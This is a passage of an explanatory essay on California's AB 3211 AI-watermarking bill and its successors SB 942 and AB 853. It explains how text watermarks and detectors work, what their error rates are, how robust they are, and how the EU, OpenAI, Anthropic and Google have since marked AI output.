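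The letter's other arguments are harder to limit to SB 1047. A patchwork of state labelling rules would burden a company that sells one image generator nationwide, perhaps more than a patchwork of safety plans would. Right after making its exception for the states, OpenAI wrote that the telephone and the internet "are primarily regulated by the federal government" and that AI should be treated the same way. Any objection to SB 1047 on that principle also applies to AB 3211. TechNet was more consistent, since it asked for federal standards on watermarking as well.

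As a test, Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI would support SB 1047's duties if Congress passed them and federal agencies enforced them. OpenAI's letter contains no answer. In it, the company objected to enforcement by California's attorney general and a new state board, but did not name a safety duty it would refuse under federal law.

Mowshowitz went too far in concluding that OpenAI had no particular problem with states regulating AI. The company had only accepted state laws on specific subjects, and it has kept roughly to that position since. In August 2025 OpenAI again warned Newsom about a patchwork of state rules and asked California to align its rules with national and global standards. A year later OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) backed a state bill, co-authored by Wicks, to protect children who use companion chatbots.

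## Whether the requirements could be met, and what later laws kept

Mowshowitz said nobody knew how to build a 99% accurate decoder, while Passoja said the technology already existed. Which of them was right depends on what the decoder has to find. Reading a hidden mark that a company has put into its own system's text is fairly easy, if the text is long and nobody has rewritten it. Recognising text that never had a mark is much harder, and the exception in the April version of the bill required it.

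### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermark is hidden in low-stakes choices. In its example, "grey" and "overcast" might be about equally likely after "The weather today was cold and", and readers won't care which they get.

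*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to watermark text. Before generating each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to pick a random set of "green" tokens. It slightly raises their probability, then samples as usual. The green set changes at every step, so no particular word becomes unusually common, but a page of text contains more green tokens than would be expected by chance.

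A detector with the same key works out the green set at each position and counts. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. If half of all tokens are green each time, a text of n tokens with g green ones gets the score

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4).

A human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A count of 140 gives a score of 5.7, which roughly one human text in a hundred million would reach by chance. A count of 110 gives a score of 1.4, which is weak evidence of a watermark. Whoever runs the detector sets the rate of false alarms in advance by choosing the score at which a text is flagged.

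Favouring green tokens distorts the model's probabilities a little. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already found a way to avoid this while working at OpenAI in 2022. In his scheme, the key and the preceding words determine a random-looking number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, and these numbers replace the ordinary random draw. Each token still comes up about as often as the model's probabilities imply, but the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers. The detector adds up −log(1 − r) over the whole text. Human writing averages 1 per token, and watermarked writing averages more. Google's SynthID and Anthropic's watermark for Claude use the same kind of scheme.

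All these methods act after the model has calculated its probabilities, so a company can add one to an existing model without retraining it. Anthropic is now doing this for Claude models that it released before August 2026. But the watermark depends on the model having several plausible words to choose from. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, only "Mathematica" fits. Short texts, factual passages and exact code offer fewer such choices, so they carry less of a signal.

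### OpenAI's unreleased tool

The Wall Street Journal revealed the details of OpenAI's text watermark in August 2024. In a blog post about the story, the programmer Willison (2024) noted that working prototypes had existed for a couple of years. Documents seen by the Journal rated the tool "99.9% effective", according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool*, a copy of The Verge's story. That figure does not distinguish between watermarks the tool missed and human text it wrongly flagged.

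OpenAI confirmed the work in a 4 August update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the method highly accurate, even when parts of the text had been paraphrased, but said that bad actors could trivially get round it by having software rework the whole text. It also worried that a watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. According to Aaronson's *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, however, the company's leadership mostly feared that customers would leave for a chatbot without a watermark. Aaronson had hoped California would pass a law covering every company, which would have removed that fear.

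The news led Mowshowitz to qualify his claim about the decoder. A reader of his August postscript asked why academics had not built an open-source version if the job was so easy. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already released an open-source detection method. By December 2023, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) had compared several schemes for text quality, the length of text they needed and resistance to tampering, and judged the current ones "good enough to be deployed".

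But Mowshowitz conceded too much in his correction. The April exception was for systems without watermarks, and a watermark reader has nothing to detect in their output, so his original claim was better for unmarked text.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains that AI text is hard to identify without a watermark because Claude could answer a question in so many ways that a person may well write something similar by accident, while hardly anyone would reproduce a watermark that way. Commercial detectors such as Pangram therefore have to rely on the verbal habits of AI models.

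In May 2024 OpenAI announced a classifier that recognised about 98% of pictures from its DALL·E 3 model and wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5% of pictures not made with AI, which comes to nearly 99% accuracy on an equal mix of the two. However, it mistook 5 to 10% of other AI models' images for DALL·E 3's. Whether it would have passed the April test depended on which pictures an examiner chose, but it was an exaggeration to suggest that nobody knew how to come close for images.

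### What 99% would have meant in practice

Even a decoder that met the standard would have made many mistakes. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 items, of which 50,000 are synthetic, and its decoder classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It correctly flags 49,500 synthetic items and wrongly flags 9,500 of the other 950,000, so about 16% of its 59,000 flags are false. If only 10,000 of the items were synthetic, half the flags would be false.

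A watermark reader can avoid most of this because its operator can require a higher score. If only one human text in a million would reach the threshold by chance, the platform would expect about one false flag, but it would miss more of the weakly marked texts. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), a paper on faster watermarking, calls false positives negligible at strict thresholds on long enough texts and warns against testing very short ones. Volume still matters, as OpenAI pointed out in 2024. At the same threshold, a billion human texts would produce about a thousand false flags.

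### How well the marks survive

Somebody willing to do a little extra work can remove the mark left by Aaronson's schemes and their descendants. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the signal and a complete rewrite to destroy it. Aaronson sees promise in newer schemes that mark the meaning of a passage instead of its words, but he cites a theoretical result suggesting that no text watermark can be foolproof.

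OpenAI's current watermark, textGrain, gives up some strength to keep the model's answers varied. Under Aaronson's scheme, the same prompt tends to produce the same answer, so textGrain leaves part of each token choice to ordinary chance. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) calculates how this affects detection after people edit the text. In the paper's model, the share of tokens that keep their mark falls as n^−p in a text of n tokens, and the model's uncertainty about the next token falls as n^−q. The basic version of textGrain can be detected only when p + q is below 1/2. For Aaronson's scheme, 2p + q has to be below 1, which is easier to satisfy.

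In a 10,000-token text where the model typically gives the most likely token a probability of 84% (q = 0.2), about 6% of the tokens would need to keep their marks for textGrain to be detectable, compared with about 2.5% for Aaronson's scheme. The theorem concerns very long texts and ignores constant factors, so these numbers show only the direction and rough size of the difference. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also built a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and stays detectable where textGrain does not, so textGrain's weaker detectability comes from its design.

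A surviving mark can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that Claude's mark may show up in a human text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. This is unlikely for proofreading, since Anthropic says a handful of corrections may be too few to register, but Claude generates every word of a translation. The April text of AB 3211 would have required platforms to distinguish fully synthetic from partly synthetic content, and this kind of watermark can't show the difference.

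OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July because files easily lose their C2PA metadata, as its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains.

The durability of such watermarks is still in dispute. OpenAI says they can survive screenshots better than metadata does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713*, an analysis from April 2026, makes the same two complaints TechNet made in 2024, that watermarks are easy to strip and can be faked. The committee was describing watermarks in general, while OpenAI was describing a product it had just adopted, and neither gave a failure rate. If the committee is right about forgery, an "AI" label is weaker evidence that content is AI-generated than it appears to be.

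### Europe makes companies mark text

On 2 August 2026 the European Union began requiring AI providers to mark their systems' output in machine-readable form. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes the duty, which covers text as well as pictures and sound, in *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Older systems had until 2 December to comply, according to ComplianceHub.

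Anthropic now watermarks text worldwide from Claude models launched since August, and Google watermarks text in its Gemini app. *Are AI Companies Watermarking Their Outputs?* (2026), a guide by the proofreading firm Vappingo, reports that OpenAI started introducing the textGrain watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU on 5 October, and that customers who build on its models elsewhere can switch it on. So TechNet's claim that nobody could obey a duty to watermark text has turned out to be wrong, at least for companies that run their own models. But Anthropic and OpenAI let only approved organisations use their text detectors, whereas AB 3211 would have required a free public decoder.

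Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's decision, writing in August 2026 that watermarking was "pro-social" and that extending it to all of Claude's users cost nothing extra. In 2024 he had mostly objected to the standard the bill set and how widely it applied, so this is less of a reversal than it sounds.

### Open-weight models

The usual text watermark is applied by the software that randomly chooses each next word. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out. In October 2024, Christ, Gunn and colleagues wrote that existing methods did not work for such models and proposed what they called the first scheme that did. They altered the model's parameters so that its output carried a mark wherever it ran, and proved that, under certain assumptions, nobody could remove it. Mowshowitz was therefore describing the technology fairly when he doubted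 in mid-2024 that an open-weight language model could comply with AB 3211.

It has improved since. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) puts the mark into some of the "experts", the specialised blocks that make up certain large models. From 300 tokens of text, its detector found 92.5% of marked texts on average and wrongly flagged about 1% of unmarked ones. In the example of a million items, about 17% of its flags would be false if every synthetic item came from a marked model. The mark also made the text 11.6 to 16% harder for another language model to predict, a common sign of lower quality, and lowered scores on a coding test by up to 3.5%. A developer could now make a serious attempt to comply, but the result would be worse than what a company can achieve on its own servers.

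### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, less than three weeks after AB 3211 died. *Senate Bill No. 942* (California Legislature, 2024) requires large AI providers to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, to let users add a visible one, and to offer a free detection tool. Wicks then got much of the rest of her plan into law with AB 853, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025) added duties for platforms, hosting sites and makers of cameras, phones and recorders.

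The duties for AI providers began on 2 August 2026, after AB 853 postponed them from January. Platforms and hosting sites must comply from 1 January 2027, and manufacturers from 1 January 2028, for new devices only.

| Mowshowitz's objection to AB 3211 | SB 942 and AB 853 | Avoided? |
|---|---|---|
| No size threshold | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users for AI providers and over 2 million for platforms; none for hosting sites or device makers | Mostly |
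| Covered text | Duty to mark covers images, video and audio only | Yes |
| Absolute standards | Hidden mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible" | Partly |
| Hosting rule | Sites may not "knowingly" offer a system that does not place the required marks | Partly |
| Penalties | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation for providers, platforms and device makers | Yes |

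SB 942's standard for hidden marks is closer to "maximally indelible" than its reputation as a lenient law suggests. The law requires a mark to contain certain information only to the extent "technically feasible and reasonable", but its durability requirement omits the word "reasonable". A prosecutor could therefore argue that the best available technique is compulsory because it is feasible, whatever it costs, which was Mowshowitz's complaint in 2024. A provider could make a decent reply that the law also requires marks to be consistent with widely accepted industry standards.

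The hosting rule is the least clear. The more natural reading is that it covers only systems whose providers already have a duty to mark, since the marks must be "pursuant to" the section on large providers. That would leave out hobbyists and text models. But the rule refers to any "GenAI system", with no exception for old ones. It is also unclear whether marking software that a user can delete would satisfy the rule. The word "knowingly" at least protects a site that doesn't know a model is failing to mark its output.

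The penalties are far smaller than those Mowshowitz feared. A provider that broke one duty every day for a year would owe about $1.8 million, compared with the $7 billion he had calculated for Meta. AB 853 requires platforms to look for provenance data, show what they find and avoid knowingly stripping it. It drops much of what he expected to annoy people. Users don't have to declare what they upload, and platforms don't have to label every human photograph or announce anything in audio clips.

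However, platforms only have to detect data that follows a widely adopted specification from a standards body. C2PA metadata probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a company's own watermark does. A screenshot of an AI-generated image doesn't carry the original's metadata, so a platform where someone posts one may have no duty to look for any watermark that remains.

In 2026 Wicks proposed a small correction, AB 2713, because copyright owners feared that AB 853 would encourage piracy by letting platforms offer downloads of marked content. The California Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026) would let platforms offer the provenance data by itself instead. The privacy committee approved the bill 15 to 0, and it was ready for a vote of the full Assembly in late April.

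OpenAI's products already do much of what SB 942 requires. Its checking page accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and other companies can connect their software to it. Users can also ask for a visible mark on an image, according to an OpenAI help page. The checking page does not list video as a supported file type, which would be a gap for any video generator with enough users to fall under the law. It is hard to know how much credit California deserves, because the European duty began on the same day.

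### Did Washington deal with deepfakes?

The federal government acted on one kind of deepfake, as Mowshowitz had expected. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The law criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

For this harm, removal is a better remedy than AB 3211's labels. But Mowshowitz had also said that acting somewhat late would not be a big problem. The fake images of 16 California eighth-graders circulated in February 2024, 15 months before Trump signed the act and 27 months before platforms had to obey the removal rule. Websites that make such images received over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to a lawsuit cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

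The act does not cover fake election recordings or fraudulent video calls, and it does not require anyone to mark AI content. California passed two laws on election deepfakes in 2024, AB 2655 and AB 2839, but by April 2026 legal challenges had stopped the state from enforcing either one.
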